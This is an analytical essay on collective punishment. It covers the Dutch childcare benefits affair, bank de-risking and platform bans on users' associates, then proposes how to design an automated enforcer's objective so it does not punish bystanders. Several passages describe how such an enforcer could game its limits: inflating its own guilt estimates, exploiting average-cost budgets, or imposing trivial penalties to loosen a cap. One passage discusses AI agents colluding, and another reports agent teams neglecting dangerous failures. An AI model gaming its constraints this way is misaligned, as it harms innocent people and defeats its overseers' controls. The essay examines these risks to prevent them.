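Under pressure to prevent fraud, money laundering or abuse, Dutch tax officials, banks and online platforms have all penalized people for their connection to someone else, and they faced few consequences for wrongful penalties. Records from agencies and companies cannot show how much a group penalty reduced violations, because these enforcers rarely leave a comparable group unpunished. The records are better evidence of who chose the penalty, what that person knew and what consequences the enforcer faced for a mistake.

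### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Since 2005 the Dutch tax office has paid parents an allowance toward childcare. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect other benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action. The tax office then received €25 million a year for extra checks, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020). The office had to earn this back every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly, and its benefits department worked to that target until 2019.

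This target rewarded the office for refusing claims or taking money back, so it worked more like a bonus for punishing than a target for keeping violations low. A wrongful refusal would presumably count as a saving until the parent got it reversed. Reversals were slow, partly because of the target. In December 2018 a new director had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had been doing checks to meet the target.

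In August 2013 tax officials set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to investigate people who organized large-scale fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. The CAF 11 case concerned an agency, Dadim. A municipal health service had sent two warnings about it in 2011. The team visited childminders sixteen times in late 2013. On April 10, 2014, officials decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents who used the agency. They didn't inspect the agency itself until late May, and after talking to fiscal investigators and prosecutors they concluded there was no evidence of fraud there.

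*Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020), a report by the Dutch government's auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, counts the people affected by this case and 148 similar ones. Its figures are approximate because the auditors found errors and gaps in the tax office's data.

| | CAF 11 | 148 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 309 | 9,402 |
| Lost an allowance before officials had checked them | 163 (53%) | 1,151 (12%) |
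| Lost an allowance after a check | 280 (91%) | 3,428 (36%) |
| Filed an objection | 247 | 1,428 |
| Waited longer than the legal limit for a decision on an objection | 232 | 994 |

The 163 parents who lost an allowance before officials investigated them suffered collective punishment, because they would have kept their payments if officials had not suspected the agency.

The 280 parents who lost an allowance after a check are harder to classify, because most of them had incomplete or incorrect paperwork or had not answered letters. But the tax office demanded practically every invoice and proof of payment for two years, and it did this almost automatically to clients of a suspect agency, even when it had no reason to suspect the individual parent. A parent at another agency who was missing the same receipt would probably have kept the allowance.

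The penalty was also far too harsh for the mistakes. Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had left out a signature or underpaid their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. The law did not explicitly require this, and the government's own lawyer had suggested that a partial allowance was possible. If officials thought a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to repay everything in 24 monthly installments or risk losing a car or home.

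Nobody can say exactly how many of the 309 were innocent. Most were not entitled to the allowance under the rules of the time, but the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of those rules in October 2019. Of those who objected, 49% won at least one objection. In about 60% of the successful objections that the auditors examined, the parent had sent the requested documents for the first time. Sending them this late is weak evidence of dishonesty, because in 2014 the tax office sent no reminders, and parents with incomplete files could add documents only by filing a formal objection.

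The number of victims in the affair as a whole is disputed. About 44,000 people have received compensation, but at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to a newspaper's unnamed sources cited by NL Times (2026). The government had counted parents as victims if the tax office stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. In 2020 Auditdienst Rijk had advised looking at each person's situation before calculating compensation in the CAF cases.

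Senior officials knew that innocent parents would suffer. In February 2014 one of them described an agency's clients as 80% "bad" and 20% "good", and the head of the tax office accepted the approach anyway. The official later admitted that the percentages were assumptions. In the 148 other cases, only 36% of the people involved lost an allowance after a check, and missing data could raise this to about half at most. Officials did not check everyone equally closely, so these results are not a reliable test of the 80% figure, but they do not support it.

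The tax office also had a self-learning risk model, trained on correct and incorrect past applications, that used several dozen indicators to select new applications for a manual check. Staff then decided how thorough the check should be. An official put the CAF 11 parents into the intensive checks with an order form that covered the agency's clients, not because this model had given them a high score.

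The practice of stopping benefits without a prior check ended in July 2016, and in March 2017 the court ruled that it had been unlawful. The National Ombudsman described the treatment of the CAF 11 parents in a report in August 2017, but for almost two years ministers regarded it as an isolated case. The government ended the "all or nothing" approach in December 2019, a month after an advisory committee found institutional bias in the CAF 11 case.

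### Banks that closed whole categories of accounts

Banks have to keep criminals from laundering money through their accounts, and regulators can fine them heavily if they fail. Some banks have responded by refusing to serve entire categories of customers, a practice known as de-risking. *De-risking*, guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lists money transmitters, charities and fintech companies as especially affected. Banks say de-risking helps them meet their legal obligations.

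Simple arithmetic can lead a bank to this policy. Suppose a small money transmitter earns a bank $2,000 a year, one in 1,000 such customers launders money, and each case costs the bank $5 million in fines. The expected fine is $5,000 per account, so the bank loses $3,000 a year on each account it keeps without review. If a review that reliably detects laundering costs $3,000, reviewing the account loses money too. The cheapest option is to close all 1,000 accounts, although 999 of the customers are honest. If each account earned $4,000 instead, reviews would pay for themselves and the honest customers could stay. In both cases, the calculation leaves out the harm to honest customers of losing their accounts.

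The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, has objected to such closures. Its standards require a bank to drop a customer only when the bank has considered that customer's case and cannot reduce the risk. In an October 2014 statement, FATF rejected the "wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" without serious attention to their level of risk. It also reminded banks that recent penalties concerned extreme cases, in which banks had deliberately broken the law, some for more than a decade.

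FATF has also told regulators that its approach does not require "zero failure" and that they should respond proportionately to a bank's failures. This guidance addresses the cause more directly than an appeal to banks does. In the example, a fine of $1 million per case would reduce the expected fine to $1,000 per account, so the bank would earn more by keeping the money transmitters than by closing their accounts.

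No one knows how many honest customers lost their accounts. FATF's *De-risking goes beyond AML/CFT* (2015) said that the evidence on the causes, scale and impact of de-risking needed to improve. The remedy so far has mostly been guidance. The FCA tells banks that they can manage the risk of money laundering without wholesale closures, and the Council of Europe's *De-risking* repeats the objection to such closures.

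Under the counterfactual test, a bank punishes charities collectively if it drops all of them as customers because of a scandal at one. If it drops them because it has always considered charities risky, it is profiling them.

### Bans on people linked to a banned user

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, faced pressure over safety after a series of shootings and deaths at rented homes. It permanently banned parties, and it bans some people because of who they know. Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users* describes a woman named Amanda, whom the company banned in January 2023 after she booked a house with her boyfriend's credit card. She had no criminal record, but her boyfriend had one for what she called a white-collar charge. The company rejected her appeal two days after she made it.

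When Vice asked about the case, Airbnb invited the boyfriend to appeal and said that Amanda would stay banned unless he got his account back. Evidence about her own conduct would not have helped her. On her own, she could have escaped the ban only by proving that the two were not close.

Airbnb called its bans on people who are likely to travel with a banned user a "necessary safety precaution." It gave the example of someone rebooking a banned guest's canceled reservation with the same credit card. The company would not say how often it bans associates, so the number of innocent people banned this way is unknown. It apologized for banning the parents of the activist Lauren Southern and called that ban a mistake.

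YouTube's termination rules mainly target people who return under another name. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, someone who loses a channel may not use, own or create any other, and nobody may lend them one. In November 2025 YouTube removed the channel of Enderman, a technology YouTuber with more than 350,000 subscribers. The notice for his second channel cited an association with a channel that had three copyright strikes, YouTube's formal marks for infringement. PiunikaWeb's *YouTube AI error terminates Enderman channel* (2025) reports that this was a Japanese channel, that Enderman said he had no connection to it, and that YouTube later restored his channel.

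A month later, YouTube removed the channel of SplashPlate, who makes Pokémon videos, for supposedly evading a ban. Another channel had reposted one of his videos with his watermark still on it, and YouTube apparently mistook him for the copier, according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. Enderman's and SplashPlate's cases look like mistaken identity rather than collective punishment.

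Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses wave of sudden channel bans* reports that YouTube reviewed hundreds of complaints in November 2025 and found that most of its decisions had been correct, with no widespread bug. But YouTube did not disclose how many terminations it reverses on appeal, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*.

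Even rare mistakes could affect many people. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) analyzed the European Union's database of moderation decisions and found that platforms reported more than 10 million account terminations a month in the second half of 2025. If one in 1,000 of these had punished an innocent person for a link to somebody else, more than 10,000 people a month would have been affected.

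Game companies are unusually open about penalizing cheaters' associates. In 2026 the developer of *ARC Raiders*, an online shooter, began extending a cheater's ban to everyone in the cheater's "family" on the game store Steam, a group of up to six people in a household who can share games. Cheaters had used the feature to switch accounts after a ban, according to Aggregoctt's *Arc Raiders cracks down on cheaters with sweeping Steam Family bans*. The other members' suspensions last as long as the cheater's. Mein-MMO's *In Arc Raiders, innocent people are now also banned on Steam* reports that they lose only the copy the cheater shared with them. But the developer said that someone who leaves the family and buys their own copy must wait for the existing ban on their account to expire.

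Valve, which runs Steam, has a similar rule for the owner of a shared game. If one brother cheats while playing the other's copy, the owner gets banned too, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam upgrades its Family plan*. This rule fits poorly with Valve's advice to developers to ban only players who gained an unfair advantage, since the owner may not have known about the cheating.

Other rules depend more on what the associate did. In Valve's *Counter-Strike 2*, people who played in a group with a convicted cheater lose their rank and rating, according to PC Gamer's *Valve issues day-one warning to Counter-Strike 2 cheaters*. Some of that rating may have come from games the cheater won for them, so removing it partly reverses an unfair gain, but players who didn't know about the cheating can also lose rating they earned honestly. Blizzard says it penalizes only *Overwatch 2* players who "conspicuously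 group with cheaters in an attempt to benefit", according to Dot Esports. This rule punishes associates for their own conduct, provided Blizzard has evidence of the attempt.

### Prejudice, cost saving or real evidence

Dillbary and Miceli argue that self-interest and bigotry often lie behind group penalties. They also think a narrow concern with saving resources can lead enforcers to punish groups instead of investigating fully. An enforcer might also penalize associates because a link does help identify offenders. These explanations can overlap, but they differ in what they imply about who gets penalized and what happens when somebody proves their innocence.

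The evidence of prejudice is strongest in the Dutch affair. Minutes from 2012 and 2013 show managers in the benefits department discussing migrant workers from Poland, Bulgaria and Romania as a group, and agreeing that Bulgarians should be fined in any case. Auditdienst Rijk found searches that included people's first and second nationalities in about 100 of the 149 case files. The 2020 inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, but a second inquiry examined discriminatory profiles in *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). Dual nationality had counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

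Prejudice may therefore have influenced which agencies and families officials suspected, but it explains less about why they stopped payments to all of an agency's clients. Officials were already doing this at various childcare organizations before the 2013 fraud and the €25 million target, so the target cannot have started the practice, although it gave the office a reason to continue.

Enforcement can also be biased without hostile intent. In Gizmodo's *Airbnb Admits to Banning People for Being ‘Closely Associated’ With Bad Guests*, Albert Fox Cahn, the director of an anti-surveillance group, says that automated background checks make more errors about people with non-English surnames. When Airbnb extends a mistaken ban to the person's friends, it repeats the error. Airbnb warns in *Personas informācijas pārbaudes ierobežojumi*, its page on the limits of background checks, that it cannot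 guarantee the accuracy of the names and birth dates the checks rely on.

Cost saving is the best explanation for the banks. FATF (2014) lists concerns about profitability among the causes of de-risking, along with capital rules, anxiety after the financial crisis and fear for the bank's reputation. Cost saving explains the Dutch tax office less well, because checking two years of invoices for each parent takes a lot of work. But the office did save effort by stopping payments first and leaving parents to prove their entitlement. When parliament created the system, the cabinet rejected a hardship clause, in effect because exceptions would slow down an office that had to run like a machine.

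Links between people had some value as evidence. If someone rebooks a banned guest's exact reservation with the same card, the same guest is very probably involved. Banks sometimes have little other evidence. IIF (2020), a banking industry submission, points out that privacy and secrecy laws can prevent one bank from telling another about the customers behind a payment, and that the second bank may then have to block the payment.

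In other cases the evidence was weaker than it looked. After checks, 91% of CAF 11 parents lost an allowance, but this was weak evidence that officials had picked the right agency. Another ministry, planning its own campaign against bad childminding agencies, already knew that about 80% of them had no timesheets, so close checks would have found faults among parents almost anywhere. To show that the link to Dadim mattered, officials would have needed to check parents at other agencies just as closely. Similarly, Airbnb's bans on associates are only as well founded as the original bans, and in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Group Demand Re Airbnb Arrest and Conviction Records Policy*, civil rights groups dispute that criminal records predict trouble at a rental.

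How the enforcers responded to correction also suggests how much they cared about the evidence. YouTube restored Enderman's channel, as one would expect if it had sincerely mistaken him for someone else. Airbnb will reinstate a person removed for associating with a banned user if the two turn out to be strangers, but not if they are close, even when the person is innocent. The Dutch tax office found no fraud at the agency but kept demanding money from its clients, which is hard to explain by the value of the original evidence.

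### Who or what chose the group penalty

People chose the group penalties in all of these cases. Dutch officials signed the order to stop the parents' allowances, bank managers decided which kinds of customers to drop, and Airbnb, Valve and the developer of *ARC Raiders* adopted rules that penalize users for their associates. The cases are evidence that people under pressure will accept harm to bystanders, but not that a program trained to reduce violations would discover group penalties by itself.

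A company may write a rule against evading bans but leave software to determine which accounts belong together, and therefore whom the rule affects. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* notes that it is unclear how YouTube makes that judgment. The developer of the online game *Once Human* has been more open about using both a group policy and software. In January 2026 it announced stronger action against groups that "carry" cheaters, and admitted in the same post that its AI model still had a slight chance of triggering false bans. The developer chose to target groups, but the model's errors could also lead to bans for people who had done nothing wrong.

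The Dutch risk model came closest to learning to punish a whole group. From April 2014 to October 2018, officials gave it an indicator for whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Auditdienst Rijk, supplying the indicator was a matter of policy, but the self-learning system determined automatically whether to use it. The Dutch data protection authority later found the processing discriminatory. Under the counterfactual test, this was profiling, not collective punishment.

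The same system might also have learned to score parents by their agency. In February 2014 the tax office's anti-fraud managers decided to add the CAF case files to the sources for risk selection. If the model could use those files, and clients of suspect agencies had more errors in their paperwork, training would have favored raising the score of every parent at such an agency, including those whose paperwork was in order.

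## Writing an objective that rules out collective punishment

A designer who wants to keep an enforcer from scoring people by their agency or address can change what the training rewards, what the enforcer may do, or what information it may use. Each of the five main ways to do this still permits some group penalties when used alone.

### A price on wrongful penalties

The simplest change is to subtract points for every bystander the enforcer penalizes. As in the ten-account example, the enforcer then weighs a person's chance of guilt, q, against the price of a wrongful penalty, c. If penalizing a guilty person prevents one violation, a penalty raises the score when

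q / (1 − q) > c.

The left side is the odds of guilt. A 95% chance of guilt means odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so a designer who wants the enforcer to be 95% sure has to weight one wrongful penalty as heavily as 19 violations. Legal theorists apply the same rule to trials. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call it Kaplan's formula, under which a court convicts if the chance of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the chance of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one.

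| Price of one wrongful penalty, in violations | Confidence the enforcer needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

Dillbary and Miceli open their article with two maxims that correspond to values in this table. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which suggests a value of 10. A saying attributed to Otto von Bismarck reverses this, which suggests a value of 0.1. At that value, the enforcer would suspend all ten sellers at an address with one unknown culprit, because each has a 10% chance of being guilty.

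Even a heavy weight on suspending innocent sellers does not rule out group penalties. If nine of the ten sellers are innocent and each innocent suspension counts as much as 19 violations, suspending all ten counts as much as 9 × 19 = 171 violations. The enforcer still gains if the suspension prevents more than that, perhaps because news of it deters sellers across a very large site.

The objective must also count a wrongful penalty more heavily the longer it lasts, as the ten-account example showed. If the culprit would commit one violation a week, counting each week of wrongful suspension as 19 violations keeps the required confidence at 95%.

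In live use, an operator usually learns that a penalty was wrongful only when somebody appeals. If one wrongly suspended seller in five wins an appeal, and the enforcer is trained on appeal results, each wrongful suspension counts on average as much as 3.8 violations, and the confidence in a seller's guilt required for a suspension drops to 79%. This problem does not arise in a simulator, where the developer knows who is guilty.

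### A cap on the average

Some designers will find it easier to limit the number of wrongful penalties than to say how many violations a bystander's account is worth. The standard tool for this is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second running total to ordinary reinforcement learning. On the marketplace, it would work like this:

1. At the start of a week, the enforcer observes the current state, such as recent reviews, complaints and suspensions.
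2. It chooses an action, such as suspending one seller.
3. The state changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance.
4. The enforcer receives a reward, here minus the number of fake reviews.
5. It also incurs a cost, here the number of bystanders it has just penalized.
6. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget, d.

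Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe how many algorithms handle the budget. They maximize

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and raise the multiplier λ when the cost is over budget. This multiplier is a price on wrongful penalties that the algorithm sets for itself.

A budget for wrongful penalties limits only their average rate, so an enforcer can stay within it and still punish whole groups. Suppose the operator allows 5% of penalties to be wrongful, or 50 out of 1,000. The enforcer could suspend five groups of ten sellers, each with one violator and nine innocent members, and 45 of those penalties would be wrongful. It would stay within the budget as long as no more than five of the other 950 penalties were wrongful.

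Whether the enforcer punishes whole groups depends on how much of its allowance for wrongful suspensions is left over. In the ten-account example, suspending the best suspect prevents 0.4 violations and wrongs 0.6 people on average, so it prevents more violations per wrongful suspension than suspending everyone. But if only 20 addresses have an unknown culprit, suspending the best suspect at each uses just 12 of the 50 wrongful suspensions allowed. The remaining 38 are enough to suspend everyone at four of the addresses. A designer who sets a generous cap to allow for honest mistakes may therefore leave room for group penalties.

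A percentage cap also rewards the enforcer for imposing many easy penalties, because each correct penalty raises the number of wrongful ones allowed. If at most 5 percent of penalties may be wrongful, an enforcer that imposes 171 correct penalties may also punish nine bystanders. It could raise its count of correct penalties by suspending people for trivial violations that are easy to prove.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the same flaw with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the budget. They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. In the worst 10% of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the averaging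 flaw explains only part of these overruns. The flaw was clearest in an algorithm whose average cost was 19, within the budget, but whose worst runs averaged 139. Stricter limits on the worst runs made the robots almost useless at the most closely studied task. The limits worked much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit, which often had ways to be both safe and fast. An enforcer with poor evidence may be more like the robots that became almost useless, because few of its available penalties are both accurate and effective.

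*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a stricter limit that applies after every possible history, so staying well below it early on does not allow an agent to exceed it later. On the marketplace, the designer could allow at most 0.5 expected wrongful suspensions from the moment the enforcer finds fake reviews at an address. Suspending all ten sellers would then break the limit, even if the enforcer had wrongly suspended no one elsewhere. But the limit is still on an expected number, so the enforcer could meet it by suspending all ten with a probability of one in eighteen.

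Gan and Mandal also show that the best policy under this limit may have to depend on how the current situation came about. Their algorithm can efficiently compute a close approximation of such a policy. An enforcer built this way might treat two sellers in identical positions differently because of earlier events, which would be hard to explain to the seller who was treated worse.

Another method converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action, as in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Whether this prevents group punishment depends on how the budget is converted. If the enforcer divided its remaining allowance by the remaining weeks, an allowance of 50 wrongful suspensions per year would block a group suspension in January. But after 47 weeks without a mistake, the limit would be ten per action, and the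 enforcer could suspend a whole address in December.

### An evidence threshold for each decision

The enforcer may penalize a person only if the evidence makes that person's guilt at least, say, 95% likely. This threshold applies to each person separately, and good results elsewhere do not justify an exception.

If exactly one member of a group committed a violation, the members' chances of guilt add up to 100%, so at most one member can be above 50%. Any threshold above 50% therefore stops the enforcer from penalizing two people for one person's violation, as long as the enforcer estimates the chances correctly.

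To estimate the odds that a person is guilty, the enforcer should multiply the odds before it has any evidence about that individual by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the person is guilty as if the person is innocent. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) gives the rule that new evidence justifies acting when its likelihood ratio is at least the required odds divided by the starting odds. For one of ten equally suspicious sellers, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so reaching 19 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 171. A device log would have to be 171 times as likely to point to this seller if she were the culprit as if she were not.

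Without the shared address to narrow the search, the enforcer needs far stronger evidence. Suppose that one seller in 1,000 posts fake reviews, and that a detector flags 90% of offenders and 1% of honest sellers. On a site with 100,000 sellers, it flags 90 offenders and 999 honest people, so only about 8% of those flagged are guilty. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that when offenders are rare, even a very low false-positive rate can mean that most of the people flagged are innocent. For 95% of flagged sellers to be guilty, the detector would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, and its actual ratio is 90.

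US courts have struggled to apply a similar rule about individual suspicion. Dillbary and Miceli describe *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which police with a warrant for a tavern and one employee also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that the police needed a specific suspicion about each person. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer found drugs in a car with three occupants and warned that he would arrest all three unless somebody admitted ownership. Nobody did, so he arrested them all, and one of them, Pringle, confessed later that day. The Court upheld his arrest, partly because people in a small car are often involved in something together. If only one of them had owned the drugs, each would have had about a one-in-three chance of being guilty, and a rule requiring a probability of guilt above 50% would have prevented the arrests.

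An enforcer that estimates guilt itself can meet a threshold by overestimating it. If training rewards the enforcer for fewer violations, inflated estimates will earn a higher reward because they permit more suspensions. The designer should therefore train a separate model to estimate guilt, score it only on accuracy in cases where the truth is known, and keep the enforcer from changing it. Even accurate estimates may not protect the one honest seller among eleven offenders. If the sellers can't be told apart, each has about a 92% chance of being guilty, so a 90% threshold would allow the enforcer to suspend all twelve.

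Penalties based on a threshold can still reduce violations. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. Software scored comments for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the author. The researchers compared comments just above and just below each threshold. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the author and, in threads with 20 or fewer comments, by other participants too. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. The study counted only violations that Facebook acted on, so it could have missed users who learned to disguise their threats. But it is good evidence that acting on one person's comment can influence a whole conversation.

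### Removing group actions

The designer can also delete the command that suspends every account at an address. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists two common ways to enforce this kind of restriction. Invalid-action masking removes forbidden actions before the program chooses, while a shield replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. Both work during use as well as training, so a program cannot learn to evade them as easily as it can learn to offset a penalty with other rewards.

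The enforcer can still suspend ten sellers one at a time, however, and weak shared evidence can make each suspension look justified. Suppose it gives each seller a risk score based mainly on the thirty fake reviews that came from their shared address. All ten might score 96%, so each suspension would appear to meet a 95% threshold. Because the enforcer has counted the same evidence ten times, the scores together imply 9.6 offenders, although the evidence is equally consistent with one.

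Limiting penalties to one person per violation would stop an enforcer from punishing a whole group for a single violation. Dillbary and Miceli's model shows that this limit also gives the enforcer a reason to investigate. But if one culprit posts ten fake reviews, the enforcer could blame each review on a different seller. The limit should therefore cover all related violations at an address, with exceptions only for people identified by separate evidence. The objective also needs an evidence threshold, because an enforcer limited to one person can still pick a scapegoat at random.

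### Ignoring other people's conduct

The most direct limit applies the counterfactual test itself. Once the enforcer has assessed the evidence about a person, that person's penalty must not depend on anyone else's conduct. The designer can enforce this by splitting the program in two. The first part uses all the evidence to estimate what each person did. The second receives only the estimate for one person and sets that person's penalty.

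A stricter version would also hide other people's data from the first part. That would throw away a lot of useful evidence:

- **Identity.** A shared bank account may reveal that a banned seller has returned under another name.
- **Coordination.** If forty accounts post nearly the same review within a minute, each review may look ordinary on its own. Only a comparison reveals the scheme.
- **Elimination.** If nine of ten sellers can prove that they were offline, the tenth is probably the culprit.
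- **Exoneration.** If a neighbor admits to posting the reviews, everybody else at the address should be cleared.

Hiding neighbors' records could harm bystanders by removing evidence that somebody else was responsible. The less strict version keeps that evidence but depends on the first part of the system to use it properly. If that part reports "probably guilty" whenever a neighbor offends, the second part will impose group penalties even though it has no access to neighbors' records.

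Other people's conduct can also still direct investigations, for instance toward sellers who work beside an offender.

This limit does not make penalties accurate or fair in other respects, since suspending every seller every week would satisfy it.

### Getting more from weak evidence

All these limits are harder to work within if the enforcer can rarely identify who broke the rule. It can reduce that problem by improving attribution, concentrating its efforts, or getting help from people who know more.

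Miceli and Segerson assume that finding an offender costs more in a larger group, both overall and for each further improvement in accuracy. An operator may therefore do best to make groups smaller before a violation occurs. Reaching 95% confidence that a particular seller is the offender takes a likelihood ratio of 209 with twelve equally suspicious sellers, but only 19 with two. The warehouse's landlord could do most of the work of separating sellers in advance by giving each tenant a separate network address. This would reduce privacy, since the operator would collect more data about honest sellers too.

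An enforcer that can act on only a few cases at a time can announce whom it will pursue first. Suppose ten taxpayers each owe $100, and the tax office can seize money from only one of them. It offers to settle each debt for $50. If it picks randomly among those who refuse, and nobody else settles, each taxpayer expects to lose only $10 by refusing, so nobody settles. If the office instead announces an order, the first person on the list would be certain to lose $100 by refusing, so they settle. The second person foresees this, expects to be next, and settles too, and so on down the list. In theory, all ten settle and the office never seizes anything.

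Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested this idea in Jesús María, a district of Lima, with 13,432 people who were late paying property taxes. In half of the experiment, the district followed its usual procedure. In the other half, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would seize money from their accounts. It promised the next 400 action within twelve weeks and made no such promise to the rest. As people paid, others moved up the ranking.

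Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the prioritized half, or about 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It seized money 533 times in the half with the list and 531 times in the half without it. The first group's deadline made a large difference. Second-priority status helped only slightly, and people in the lowest group became slightly less likely to pay.

The district already knew who owed the money, so the experiment addressed a shortage of enforcement capacity, not difficulty identifying offenders. A marketplace could use a list to decide which addresses to investigate first, and penalize only the people the investigation identified. That would make a small team of investigators more threatening to sellers near the top of the list. But sellers near the bottom might conclude they were safe, and an offender who could easily change address would know to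 move to one near the bottom.

**Leniency for self-reporting.** Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion this way in a European case about truck prices, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). The paper proposes, but does not test, a similar rule for AI agents that collude. The first agent to report and hand over its records would receive immunity, and agents that report later would receive less leniency.

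Leniency can't do much to deter a lone offender. Suppose again that a batch of fake reviews is worth 30, an offender loses 100 if suspended, and the enforcer traces 20% of batches. An offender who stays quiet expects to lose 20, so will confess only if the penalty for confessing is less than 20. But then the offender can post the reviews, confess, and still gain more than 10. Whenever the threat of individual punishment is too weak to deter someone, a penalty low enough to make them confess is also too weak to deter them.

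Leniency is more promising when several sellers use the same fake-review broker, because each has to worry that another will report first. To limit false accusations, the operator should give immunity only for evidence it can check, such as payment records, and should not penalize sellers for having nothing to report. Idowu and colleagues also warn that developers can copy or restart AI agents at almost no cost. Human sellers who can easily open new accounts can escape in a similar way.

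**Naming one responsible member.** When a whole group is liable, each member may wait for someone else to act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found this problem in teams of AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, which was impossible to do at the same time. Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. Their members tested the complete system less often and were less likely to fix the dangerous failures they found.

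Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety document raised the gain to about 32 points. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible nor having them review one another's work reliably closed the gap with a single agent. Appointing a lead without the document worked better for some models than others, and the study covered only Anthropic's Claude models. It also involved no punishment, so it supports giving somebody responsibility and authority, but not penalizing that person for every failure.

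On the marketplace, an agency with several employees could name one person to check reviews before they are posted. That person should be penalized only for neglecting the checks, since a duty counts under the test only if the person chose it and can carry it out. The twelve warehouse sellers have nobody who can control what the others post, but their landlord could agree to a narrower duty, such as keeping accurate connection records.

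### Violations that go unpunished

Strict limits let some guilty people escape, and the consequences can be much worse than fake reviews. Dillbary and Miceli discuss cases in which one of two parents has clearly injured a baby, but nobody can tell which. A Michigan prosecutor told them his office does not bring charges in such cases, although the child remains in danger. A 95% threshold would lead to the same result.

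An enforcer can often prevent harm without punishing anybody. Authorities can protect a child without convicting either parent. A marketplace can delete fake reviews and check new ones from the same address before they appear. These checks may delay reviews for honest sellers by a few hours, but that is far less harmful than a suspension.

A threshold also often delays a penalty instead of preventing it. Suppose that each week, a device log has a 40% chance of pointing to the true culprit and about a 6.7% chance of pointing to each of the nine other sellers. After one week, the seller it points to has a 40% chance of being the culprit. If the log points to the same seller again, this rises to 80%, and after a third time to 96%, which is enough to suspend.

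Identifying the culprit will usually take longer, because the log is wrong in most weeks. If it lists the culprit four times in ten weeks and six other sellers once each, the odds that the culprit is responsible are about 33 to 1, a probability of 97%. A repeat offender might therefore post around ten batches of fake reviews before being punished, whereas a group suspension would have stopped them after the first. This calculation assumes that the log's errors are independent. If the log lists an innocent seller every week because someone else uses her computer, the repeated entries make the enforcer more confident without making it more accurate.

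The objection is strongest for people who offend once. They leave too little evidence to reach the threshold, and knowing this may encourage others to try. Dillbary and Miceli's model implies that enforcers should leave some minor offenses unpunished when penalties are costly or fall on innocent people. That is reasonable for fake reviews, but not for a fraud that could empty thousands of buyers' bank accounts overnight. In such an emergency, an operator might want the power to freeze a whole address. A named manager should have to approve each freeze, it should expire within a day or two, and the operator should compensate the bystanders. The automated enforcer should not have this power, because training could lead it to freeze addresses routinely.

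### A recommended combination

For an enforcer like the marketplace's, the evidence threshold should do most of the work, with the other limits covering its weaknesses.

| Part | Setting for the marketplace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold | 95% for any suspension, as estimated by a separate model that training cannot change | Many one-time offenders escape, and repeat offenders last longer |
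| Actions | No address-wide commands, and one suspended seller per set of related violations unless separate evidence identifies more | Some accomplices escape |
| Other people's conduct | Usable for investigations and for establishing what a person did, but not for choosing the penalty | The operator has to build and maintain two separate programs |
| Price in training | 19 violations for each week of wrongful suspension | Developers need realistic simulations or cases in which they know who was guilty |
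| Average cap | An alarm that pauses suspensions if more than 5% prove wrongful | Honest errors sometimes stop enforcement |

The 95% figure is a judgment about how much a bystander's livelihood matters, and an operator could defend a lower one for mild penalties, such as a day's delay in publishing reviews. The threshold should be higher for a permanent closure because a mistake would harm the seller more.

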